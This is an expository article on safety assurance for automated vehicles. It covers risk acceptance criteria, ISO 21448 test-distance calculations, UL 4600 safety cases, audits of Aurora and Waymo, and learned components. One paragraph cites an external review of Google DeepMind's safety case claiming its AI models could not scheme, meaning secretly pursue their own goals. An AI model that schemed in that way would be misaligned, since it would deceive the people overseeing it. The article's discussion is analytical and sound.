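A positive risk balance means that a system prevents more harm than it causes. An emergency braking system may therefore cause a few rear-end collisions as long as it prevents more. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW used this principle for the release and approval of a level 3 system, and is one of the few accounts from a real product.

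A manufacturer following the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle keeps reducing risk until the sacrifice needed for a further reduction is out of proportion to the benefit. The 2019 text recommends ALARP for new technology without established good practice.

Minimal endogenous mortality, which comes from railway safety, starts from the lowest natural death rate in the population. This is usually the rate for children aged 5 to 15, about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 a year.

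The choice of principle can change whether a car's residual risk is acceptable. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion miles and an automated car would cause 8, but a cheap extra sensor would lower the figure to 4. Without the sensor, the car has a positive risk balance because it would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but it fails under ALARP because the manufacturer could halve the deaths at little cost.

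ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the acceptable residual risk, and UL 4600 sets no numerical limit either. Putze and colleagues note that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 don't require a team to quantify risk, although most of the suggested grounds for choosing an acceptable level depend on numbers. In Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, the safety consultancy exida welcomes the European Commission's requirement for a quantitative risk target and points out that ISO 21448 describes quantitative methods only in a non-binding annex.

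A numerical risk target should also be based on a suitable comparison group. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022) criticises criteria based on average crash rates because they often ignore the operational design domain and driver characteristics. A robotaxi limited to slow city streets in good weather should not get credit for avoiding crashes on icy country roads where it never drives. The mix of vehicles also matters. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the US death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles overall, but at about 23 for motorcycles. Excluding motorcycles would lower the benchmark and make it harder for an automated car to meet.

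### From accepted harm to test distance

Suppose the criterion allows one harm per 100 million miles, which is close to the US death rate. The most direct test is to drive until a higher rate would be implausible. ISO's example assumes a Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is *R* per mile, the probability of driving *d* miles without an event is e^(−*Rd*). For 95% confidence, a car exactly at the limit must have only a 5% chance of getting through the test. With *C* for the confidence level, the required distance is

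*d* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*.

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without harming anyone.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the actual US death rate and got 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. To estimate the same death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. They concluded that manufacturers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone. Robotaxi fleets have since grown far beyond the 55 cars Google had then, but they drive most of their miles after release, when passengers and other road users already bear the risk.

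ISO therefore suggests counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm, because it happens more often. Annex C of the 2022 edition splits the accepted harm rate *A* into the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour *R* and three conditional probabilities:

*A* = *R* · P(exposure | behaviour) · P(no control | exposure) · P(severe harm | no control).

Dividing *A* by the three probabilities gives *R*. For needless braking, suppose a vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 25% of those, and 20% of the collisions are severe enough to count. The product is 0.005, so the car may brake needlessly once per 500,000 miles. Showing this takes only 1.5 million miles:

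| Event counted | Tolerable rate | Events allowed in the test | Distance at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 per 100 million miles | 0 | 300 million miles |
| Needless braking | 1 per 500,000 miles | 0 | 1.5 million miles |
| Needless braking | 1 per 500,000 miles | 1 | 2.4 million miles |
| Needless braking | 1 per 500,000 miles | 2 | 3.1 million miles |

A team might choose a longer test that allows one event because a test that allows none often fails good cars. A car that brakes needlessly at half the limit rate has only a 22% chance of passing the zero-event test, and a car that does so at a tenth of the limit rate has a 74% chance. Allowing one event in the longer test raises these chances to 31% and 92%.

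The team has to make this choice in advance. If it plans for no events, sees one and then extends the test to 2.4 million miles, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions in the basic version of the test. After a failure, the team modifies the car if the behaviour was serious enough, and starts again.

ISO 21448 also leaves the choice of confidence level open, with no minimum. The example in its annex uses 63%, at which the required test distance equals the tolerable average distance between events. A car exactly at the limit would then pass 37% of the time. Raising the level to 99% would make the test 4.6 times as long.

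Counting needless braking shortens the test by a factor of 200, but this reduction depends entirely on the three probabilities. Suppose the car also brakes for an untested kind of overhead sign, found only in traffic so dense that a vehicle is always close behind. Exposure at these signs is 100% instead of 10%, which raises the product of the three probabilities to 0.05. If all the needless braking happened under these signs, one such event per 500,000 miles would mean one harm per 10 million miles, ten times the accepted rate. The team would need 15 million miles of testing to support the original criterion. Even if only a tenth of the braking happened there, the harm rate would nearly double.

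The test result would not show this, because the team counts only how often the car brakes and takes the probabilities from other data. An unknown scenario can therefore make the calculation wrong even if it doesn't increase how often the hazardous behaviour occurs.

### The emergency-braking example

Annex B of ISO's 2019 text shows one way to obtain the probabilities, using the example of a system that brakes automatically at speeds between 5 and 80 km/h. In this example, needless braking counts as hazardous if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds.

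Analysts simulate two cars, one behind the other, travelling at the same speed. The front car brakes at up to 0.9 g, nearly as hard as a car can on a dry road. The gap between the cars and the reaction time of the driver behind vary at random according to known distributions. After many runs, the analysts know what share of needless braking, *P*, would end in a collision at each speed. They then use accident statistics to calculate how far people drive between rear-end collisions. The required test distance is

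*D* = *P* · *m* · *N* · *K* / *A*ᵣ,

where *N* is the number of cars, *K* the average distance each travels in a year, *A*ᵣ the yearly number of rear-end collisions and *m* a safety margin. The analysts repeat this for each speed limit.

If people have one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres and 5% of needless braking events would cause one, the test distance is 100,000 km with no margin. This is the tolerable average distance between needless braking events, so completing the test without one gives only 63% confidence that the rate is tolerable. The annex suggests that a team with a cautious collision model may not need a further allowance for statistical confidence. But the team would first have to show how cautious its model is, and following drivers' reaction times are hard to predict when a car brakes for no visible reason.

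According to Betschinske and colleagues, the 2022 edition contains a simpler comparison, in which the car must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. In the same example, this allows one needless braking per 2 million kilometres instead of one per 100,000. The comparison is strict because it counts every needless braking as a collision, but lenient because it assumes the system prevents all rear-end collisions, which no emergency brake can do.

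### Objections to the formula

Putze and colleagues support splitting up the harm rate but find three faults in ISO's formula. One is that the probabilities have too few conditions. For instance, the severity term depends only on the loss of control, but it should also depend on the behaviour and the circumstances, because a collision after needless braking is likely to be worse on a motorway than in a car park.

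The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour at a time. In their example of ice on a truck, the car may follow too closely or make a bad evasive manoeuvre, and either can lead to injury. If the team allots the whole accepted harm rate to each behaviour, the total can reach twice that rate.

Finally, they object to the assumption that field data can supply the probabilities regardless of which system is driving. A car whose route planner prioritises motorways will spend more time behind trucks than the average human driver. Exposure then depends on the car's own behaviour, so the manufacturer has to measure it for that car or justify using other data.

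They propose to replace the formula with an inequality:

P(*H*) ≤ Σ P(*T*) · P(*B* | *T*) · P(*E* | *B*, *T*) · P(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*).

*T* is a triggering condition, *B* a hazardous behaviour, *E* a hazardous event and *H* the harm. The sum runs over all identified combinations and gives an upper limit, because one harm can belong to several of them.

The ice example illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the car comes up behind a truck with loose ice once every 10,000 miles and fails to keep a larger distance half the time. Ice falls in 1 of 1,000 encounters and, when the car has not kept that distance, injures someone in 1 of 50 falls. This gives one injury per billion miles. The car also swerves in 20% of all ice falls, which happen once every 10 million miles. Another vehicle is beside it in 25% of those swerves, and 10% of those cases cause an injury. This adds half an injury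 per billion miles. The total of 1.5 injuries per billion miles is 15% of a criterion that allows 10.

Each of these figures needs its own evidence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that the calculation also has to suit the kind of scenario. For a brief event, analysts multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a wrong response. For a lasting situation, such as following a truck, they multiply its share of driving time by the rate of wrong behaviour during that time. If a car spends 10% of its driving time behind trucks and accelerates wrongly once per 10,000 hours there, the overall rate is once per 100,000 hours of driving. These simple models can be inaccurate when several probabilities depend on the same thing. Fog, for instance, can hide an obstacle from the car and also leave the driver behind less time to react.

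*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same principle to the whole operational design domain, adding up exposure, crash probability and consequences over all its scenarios. However, results for one condition may not hold under another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with learned object detection from laser scans, reviews earlier work on performance targets and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

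The inequality corrects ISO's arithmetic but leaves out unknown scenarios. Putze and colleagues state that it holds only if every harm results from an identified combination. An unlisted triggering condition adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. A complete limit would need another term for harm from unidentified combinations. A team could try to obtain this term from road testing or from estimates of unseen scenarios, but could not calculate it from known scenarios.

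### Ten ways to reduce road testing

Road testing is expensive, so Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, looked for ways to get the same confidence from less road testing. They rated ten approaches on four criteria. One criterion is validity, where "positive" means that the approach introduces few new sources of error. They note that the ratings reflect their own judgement. The car supplier Continental funded the work and employed two of the co-authors.

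| Approach | Measurable effect | Validity | Readiness for use | Works without knowledge of the system's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | positive | neutral to positive | positive | positive |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | positive | neutral to positive | neutral to positive | negative to positive |
| Using redundancy | positive | neutral | positive | negative |
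| Lowering the required certainty | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Sequential testing | positive | neutral | positive | positive |
| Bayesian statistics | positive | negative to positive | negative to positive | positive |
| High-yield routes | negative to positive | negative | negative | neutral to positive |
| Extreme value analysis | positive | negative to positive | neutral | negative to positive |
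| Reusing recorded drives | positive | neutral | negative | negative |
| Scenario-based testing | neutral to positive | neutral | neutral | negative to positive |

Splitting the acceptance criterion reduced the 300 million miles to 1.5 million. A team can also split the hazardous behaviour itself. An emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it falsely predicts a collision, and most false predictions don't lead to braking. The team can estimate how often false predictions occur and what share of them leads to braking, then multiply the two. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the result has at least 95% confidence. This reduces the driving needed if false predictions are much more common than needless braking and the team can use older recordings to estimate the share that leads to braking. The team then has to show that the recordings represent the new car, and there is no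 established method for this.

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed when two sensors must both be wrong before the car misbehaves. If a camera and a radar each err in 1 of 1,000 encounters, independently of each other, both err in 1 of a million. But if the radar errs in 1% of the cases where the camera does, both err in 1 of 100,000, ten times as often. Engineers therefore have to check for shared weaknesses, and an unknown triggering condition may be what makes both sensors fail together.

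Lowering the required certainty is the easiest way to shorten a test, but Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that proposes it. Lowering the certainty without a good justification conflicts with ALARP.

In sequential testing, a team evaluates the data as it arrives and stops when the evidence is strong enough. This helps when events occur, because the team doesn't have to start again, but it does little to shorten a test without events. At 99% confidence, a sequential test without events can be shorter than the basic test only with settings under which even a car that meets its target would fail more than about 92% of the time.

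Bayesian statistics combines the test data with a prior, an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the needless-braking test still takes 1.5 million miles. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, reduces this to about 960,000. That reduction comes entirely from the change of prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

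A team can also learn more from each mile by choosing routes where failures are more likely and then correcting for that choice. For example, if test cars drive in snow ten times as often as customers will, each failure in snow counts as a tenth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, is common in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied it to road tests. The team would also need to know which features of a route cause failures.

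Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate the rate of collisions, somewhat as engineers use ordinary floods to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. In studies of human driving, it needed much less driving than the basic test and agreed with accident statistics, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision. It works best when collisions develop from the same causes as near misses. A hazard such as a sheet of ice coming off a truck may appear after thousands of uneventful miles, with no near misses to extrapolate from.

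The remaining approaches replace some of the driving. Engineers already replay recorded drives to test new software, but those recordings don't show what a new sensor, or an old one in a new position, would have recorded. Scenario-based testing avoids uneventful miles by running selected situations in simulation or on a test track. Engineers then weight the results by how often each situation occurs. It is difficult to decide when the selection is complete enough, and the review found no accepted threshold for coverage.

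Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the approaches can fully replace road testing. Scenario-based testing is the closest to a general alternative, but it still needs road data on which scenarios exist and how common they are. The researchers see the most promise in splitting the hazardous behaviour and in extreme value analysis, because both also show how the system comes close to failing. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving, suggests that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. That amount is affordable, but far less than the basic formula would require.

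### The limits of a passed test

At a 95% confidence level, a car exactly at the limit would still pass a full-length test 5% of the time, so a manufacturer that tested 20 such versions could expect one to pass by luck. Passing the test doesn't mean that a car has a 95% chance of meeting the criterion.

The distance driven also has to be representative, but Madala and colleagues point out that validation targets usually set no minimum for the scenarios it covers. A team could meet a target of 1.5 million miles on a few familiar motorways without learning much about other roads.

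The result applies to the software version that was tested. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can greatly alter its behaviour, so miles driven with one version are weak evidence for the next. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 25 days to repeat the 1.5 million miles. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have to test almost continuously, or show that an update could not have affected the behaviour in question.

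Roads also change. A city may introduce a new kind of sign that the car mistakes for a vehicle, so the car brakes needlessly more often even though the car itself hasn't changed. Or traffic may become denser, so the same needless braking causes more collisions. The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, so it cannot account for either change.

Rare, severe events are the hardest to rule out. Suppose an unknown scenario occurs once every 10 million miles and always causes severe harm, for instance by making the car swerve into oncoming traffic. This scenario alone causes harm at ten times the accepted rate, yet a car with this fault has an 86% chance of driving 1.5 million miles without meeting it. The shorter test is adequate only if the behaviour is usually harmless, and here it always causes severe harm.

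Separate criteria for different levels of severity, which ISO's example permits, make such a danger harder to overlook in planning but no easier to find by driving. If the criterion for crashes that kill several people is one per billion miles, and every occurrence of the behaviour leads to such a crash, the team again has to count the crashes themselves and needs 3 billion miles without a crash of that kind.

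## Arguing in a UL 4600 safety case that unknown risk is acceptable

When no affordable test can rule out a rare, severe event, a developer has to combine a moderate amount of testing with other evidence and, under UL 4600, explain in the safety case why the combination is enough. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 presumes that the developer will have made the risk reasonable by the first release. They say UL 4600 allows for a developer who expects to have done so but is still quite uncertain, and that it requires feedback from the road to reduce that uncertainty.

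### Claims, prompts and assessors

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, reduce a safety case to three questions. The claims answer "What does safe mean?", the arguments answer "Why do we think it's safe?", and the evidence answers "Where's the data?"

Developers start with one broad claim and break it down. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), a template from the safety consultancy Edge Case Research, starts with the claim that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three claims support it: the company has a sound safety culture, its engineers built and tested the system rigorously, and it deals properly with hazards that emerge in operation. Each of these splits further, until a claim is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support it directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree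 in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence.

UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the *safety case*", so the developer decides what the top claim means. The definition of loss is less flexible and includes property damage, environmental damage and harm to animals, which ISO 21448 leaves out.

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by prompts. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, which describes the 2020 edition, lists four grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The topics range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman told the magazine that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters". But they must justify leaving out a relevant prompt, and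 an assessor can challenge that justification. For example, a trucking company in Texas could reasonably leave out deep snow, but it could hardly justify leaving out tyre treads.

The development team assesses its own safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company at arm's length, then reviews it. Under the first edition, this assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Under the 2022 edition, the assessor also reviews the technical substance, as Koopman explains in material accompanying *The UL 4600 Guidebook*. The assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard. The company receives no certificate and does not have to publish the safety case.

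### A sample argument

Suppose a company wants to run driverless trucks on a single motorway route in a warm region. Its safety case includes the claim that scenarios it has not identified will cause no more than one serious injury per 100 million miles. It supports this claim as follows:

1. The trucks use only this route, in dry weather or moderate rain and never on ice, so they meet fewer kinds of situation than a car that can go anywhere. The evidence is the specification and software that blocks other routes.
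2. New surprises are becoming rare. Test trucks with a safety driver on board met 40 new kinds in their first 2 million miles and 4 in the next 2 million. The evidence is the test log.
3. When the system is unsure what it is looking at, it slows down, keeps its distance and pulls over if necessary. The evidence is 1,000 track tests with odd objects, in which the truck responded safely 990 times.
4. The company will track safety performance indicators, ground the fleet if they show too much risk, and correct the fault. The evidence is a written procedure.

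Four new kinds of surprise in 2 million miles is one per 500,000 miles. If the truck mishandles 1 in 100 of them, it mishandles one per 50 million miles. If half of those seriously injure someone, the rate is one serious injury per 100 million miles, which is the claimed limit.

Wagner and Carlan call this general approach "positive trust balance". Before release, a company has driven too few miles to show that its crash rate is low, so it uses testing, sound engineering, feedback from the road and its safety culture to predict the risk.

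An assessor could start with the restricted route, which limits where the company's trucks go but not what other vehicles bring onto it. For example, a truck from a colder region can arrive with ice on its roof. The weather can also change faster than the forecast, and Koopman and Widen stress that without a human driver, the vehicle itself has to detect that it has left its domain. Software that blocks other routes does not help with either problem. The company could respond with a year-long survey of the vehicles and loads on this route, and a log of every time the test trucks left their permitted conditions, including how long they took to detect it and what they did next.

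The count of surprises is open to challenge because four is a small number. At 95% confidence, the true average could be as high as 9.2 per 2 million miles, which would raise the estimate to one injury per 44 million miles. The drop from 40 to 4 may also have causes unrelated to safety. Safety drivers may have stopped reporting things they had got used to, engineers may have merged categories, or the later miles may all come from one season. To address these doubts, the company could fix the definition of a surprise in advance, collect new miles in another season and have outsiders review a random sample of the hours recorded as uneventful. If rare dangers form a heavy tail, even an accurate count may stop falling well before it reaches zero.

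A more serious weakness of the track tests is that the company's engineers chose the objects. On the road, the truck itself has to detect that it has met something it can't recognise. A system that can't recognise people in yellow raincoats, for example, would drive towards one without registering any uncertainty. If the truck detects only 90% of real surprises, it mishandles at least one in ten, and the estimate rises to one injury per 10 million miles, ten times the limit.

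Slowing down and stopping can also cause harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen point out that this often happens because a car has immobilised itself to avoid a crash. One robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Blind trials would provide good evidence here. Outsiders would choose objects that the engineers have never seen and count how often the truck fails to become cautious. The company should also test its stopping behaviour with fire crews and without a mobile phone connection, since an overloaded network reportedly stranded a group of robotaxis in 2023.

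A promise to monitor the fleet and correct faults later is not evidence that the risk is acceptable now. Wagner and Carlan themselves rule out setting low initial safety goals in the expectation that updates will fix the bugs. Counting injuries would also be a slow way to detect underestimated risk. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year at ten times the accepted risk would cause one serious injury a year on average, and would have a 37% chance of causing none in its first year. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that any evidence of underestimated risk must trigger a re-evaluation, and that the company must be able to ground the fleet in severe cases. An assessor could plant a fault in the data and measure how long the company takes to detect it and stop the trucks.

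All these safeguards can fail together. Suppose an automated truck's camera system mistakes a loose sheet of ice on the truck ahead for part of its roof. The system's estimated uncertainty stays low, so the automated truck does not slow down. The test log contains no surprise, and the indicators look normal after release. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that does not depend on the automated truck's perception, such as reports from other drivers or human review of separate video recordings.

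### Defeaters and evidence that only confirms

Even with good answers to all these objections, the argument would remain inductive. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but as Wagner and Carlan explain, they give only some grounds for the conclusion of an inductive one. The test log, track results and procedures could all be accurate, and the trucks could still meet a danger next month that injures several people. The argument can also weaken as traffic changes, even if no one has made a mistake.

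Assessors therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false or why the evidence might not support it. "The camera can mistake ice for a roof" is a defeater for the claim about cautious behaviour. "The safety drivers stopped reporting" is a defeater because it means the log no longer supports the conclusion, even if its entries are accurate. Wagner and Carlan invite readers to challenge their template by sending them defeaters.

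A developer can sometimes remove a defeater with a new test or a design change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that any remaining defeaters be residual doubts, with risks that the developer has assessed and communicated and that someone has accepted. The paper reviews a safety case from another field, Google DeepMind's argument that its AI models were not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. DeepMind had identified some defeaters itself but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case with unmitigated defeaters.

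Taken literally, that reply would keep every driverless vehicle off the road, because no developer can remove the defeater "There may be a danger we have not thought of." A developer can still estimate how much risk it represents and name the person who accepts that risk. The estimate in the sample argument therefore matters even though it is rough.

The people who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they can easily end up collecting only evidence that supports it. To limit this bias in the review, *Lessons from External Review* advises reviewers to judge the residual risk and the weakest parts of the case before reading the developer's assessment.

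Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, provides one example. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes simulations of fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022 that involved heavy trucks with human drivers. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concludes that the system would have prevented all 29. This evidence is relevant because a truck that repeated these crashes would clearly be unsafe. But the set contains only crashes that a human failed to avoid, so it could not include one that humans routinely avoid and a computer might cause, such as hitting a person it does not recognise. An assessor who wanted to challenge the claim would ask for simulations of ordinary drives that human truckers completed without incident.

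### Is absence of unreasonable risk enough?

The usual top claim for a safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, the definition of safety in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Koopman considers this too weak. According to Koopman's *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), it means in practice that a vehicle is "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and a recall usually depends on a specific defect. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. There might be no single fault for engineers to fix, but the roads could be much more dangerous than they are today.

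Koopman also rejects a positive risk balance as the only test. In another thought experiment, driverless cars reduce US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome, "and for good reason", even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

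Koopman and Widen therefore propose calling a system acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets every constraint in a set of safety constraints. The constraints come from the people the system affects, and risk includes patterns of losses as well as individual losses. In Koopman's later list, a vehicle must cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles and must avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid. It must not shift risk onto a group such as pedestrians, and it must obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. Absence of unreasonable risk remains one of the constraints. A good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another, but a vehicle that meets them all does not have to be perfect.

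The proposal also deletes the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. The trucking company could then no longer dismiss the ice-covered truck by arguing that ice is outside its domain.

Part of this criticism concerns how companies use the current definition more than the definition itself. The "societal moral concepts" in ISO's definition could rule out a system that kills 10,000 schoolchildren. Koopman and Widen accept that people could reinterpret the existing terms, but expect companies to choose whichever interpretation makes compliance cheapest. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) gives them some support. It finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles use "absence of unreasonable risk" consistently and clearly enough for developers, but leave unclear how to address anything beyond net accident statistics.

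There is a good case for a single overall limit on risk, because a developer who checks hazards one at a time could accept a hundred small risks that add up to a large one. To guard against this, UL 4600 highly recommends that developers add up the risks of the whole vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in one scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society, and evaluating residual risk means quantifying the average.

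An overall limit also suits unknown scenarios because it counts injuries from any cause, whereas a rule against blocking fire engines helps only if someone has thought of that scenario. Constraints can also lead to deaths, since a fleet that would save 30,000 people a year but fails one constraint can't be deployed until it meets that constraint. Koopman partly accepts this, writing that public acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints.

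The two approaches are compatible, since Koopman keeps the overall comparison with human drivers as a minimum. Separate limits for vulnerable groups would prevent outcomes that an average hides, but they are as hard to verify by driving as separate limits for the most severe crashes. If the trucking company also promised that road workers would suffer no more than a tenth of the accepted injuries, it would need ten times as many miles to show this. The company has to rely more on argument and less on counting injuries as the group gets smaller.

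### What developers have published and auditors have checked

Aurora's published material resembles the sample argument in several ways. The company does not send out its trucks when roads are icy. It searches for unknown hazardous scenarios through brainstorming, simulation, track tests and road tests. The trucks slow down or pull over when they cannot see well enough, and any employee can report a problem that might justify grounding the fleet.

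Aurora's report gives an oversized load, such as a windmill blade, as an example of something a developer might never have considered, though Aurora's trucks have already encountered one. Aurora also expects its system to avoid a helicopter on the motorway, without any training on aircraft, by tracking it as a generic object. A blind trial could test this prediction about an unfamiliar object.

Aurora closes a claim when the related tests pass. If a test fails, either the company resolves or mitigates the risk, or its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accepts it. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, has a similar board that accepts residual risk, approves safety cases and decides on releases, according to the company's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). Motional's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which it supports with responsible operation,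 a resilient design and competent driving. The company describes its use of UL 4600 as a "tailored application".

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, also has the absence of unreasonable risk as its top-level goal, according to its *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision to deploy as essentially an assessment of residual risk. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company bases this decision on twelve criteria because no single metric can establish safety on its own. The results feed into a broader safety case. At all three companies, insiders decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

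Outside auditors have looked at parts of this work. Two of the audits used guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and the third used it alongside UL 4600:

| Company | Auditor and year | What the auditor examined | Main yardsticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | TÜV SÜD, 2024 | Safety management across the company | AVSC report on safety management systems |
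| Waymo | TÜV SÜD, 2025 | Processes for managing and assessing the safety case | AVSC best practice on safety cases; ISO 15026-2 |
| Aurora | Edge Case, 2026 | Structure of the whole safety case and a sample of its claims | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC guidance and others |

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. Waymo (2025) reports that its programme met all the guidance in the AVSC document and the requirements of ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance cases. The audit shows that Waymo produces and maintains claims in an orderly way, but it did not measure how safely the cars drive. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) notes that Waymo and Aurora both refer to UL 4600 in their safety case documents, and that companies may use it as guidance rather than for certification.

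The 2026 audit of Aurora examined the substance more closely. Edge Case spent three months on it, had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff, and chose which claims to examine. It found the safety case well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Its announcement also states that Aurora's safety claims are "backed by hard facts", but checking a sample of claims can't establish that. If 20 claims out of 1,000 lacked proper support, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

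Edge Case also has closer ties to Aurora than an outside auditor might have. Aurora hired the firm, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he does not select projects or influence reports. Edge Case also helped UL start developing UL 4600. Earlier, according to Wagner and Carlan, it reviewed the safety case framework of Uber's self-driving unit, and Aurora adopted that framework after buying the unit. The firm knows the subject unusually well, but a second assessor without these ties would be more likely to notice assumptions that Edge Case and Aurora share.

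UL 4600 provides criteria for "the acceptability of a safety case" (quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025), so conformity means that the argument meets those criteria, not that the vehicle reaches a particular level of safety. If the trucking company relaxed its limit from one injury per 100 million miles to one per 10 million, the same evidence would support its claim much better, although the trucks would be no safer. An assessor could object that the new limit is too lax, but UL 4600 contains no figure to support the objection.

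Crash records are more direct evidence of a safety level, because they include harm from scenarios that nobody had identified. ULSE cites Waymo's 2025 report of 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But Koopman warns that no company yet has enough data to draw a credible conclusion about deaths.

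## What the standards ask of learned components and their data

Automated vehicles usually rely on learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Vehicles use them mainly to recognise what the sensors pick up, and some also use them to plan.

For ordinary car software, engineers write down what each unit should do, then design, code and test it against that requirement. If the requirement is to brake when an obstacle is less than two seconds away, a reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and a tester can try 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such line. Its requirement may be a single sentence, while thousands of labelled images determine what it treats as a pedestrian. If none of the images shows a person in a yellow raincoat, no document records the omission.

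*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) warns of a mismatch between what designers wanted and what the model learned. It describes five gaps between learned components and the car safety standards of the time: the components lack an adequate specification, engineers cannot inspect how they work, no test can cover every input, robustness is difficult to achieve, and the components can produce wrong outputs with high confidence. The paper cites an earlier analysis, which found that about 40% of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to machine learning.

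The data can partly replace the missing specification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests treating the training data and learning parameters as the source of most, if not all, of a component's low-level requirements. Reviewers can then examine the data much as they would a specification.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system, sets requirements to make the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and traces them to the safety requirements they support. One data requirement is that no image may show more than one pedestrian. This limit appears only in the data requirements, whereas in conventional software it would probably appear as a condition in the code. A company that reused the component where people cross the street in groups would need to know about it.

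### Learned components in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers learned components by treating their errors like any other functional insufficiency. A table in the introduction to the 2022 edition lists insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms as within the standard's scope. The early 2021 ISO draft had no such entry, although both it and the 2019 text mentioned machine learning.

ISO 21448 defines two kinds of insufficiency, gaps in the specification and limits in performance, which are harder to tell apart in a learned component. Suppose the written specification includes an uncommon road sign, but the sign appears in only three training images and the car misreads it. Judged against the written specification, this is a performance limit. But if the data serves as the specification, it is also a specification gap. A team that sees only a performance limit might buy a better camera when it needs more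 training images of the sign.

The guidance on machine learning is in an informative annex, so a manufacturer does not have to follow it to conform. The binding objectives in the main clauses still apply, whatever technology the vehicle uses.

The withdrawn 2019 text from ISO describes an example of the training process:

1. The team collects data from test tracks, simulation and random driving on roads.
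2. People annotate the data, marking features such as road boundaries, motorcycles and emergency vehicles, and the team checks their work.
3. A computer uses the annotated data to set the parameters of the network.
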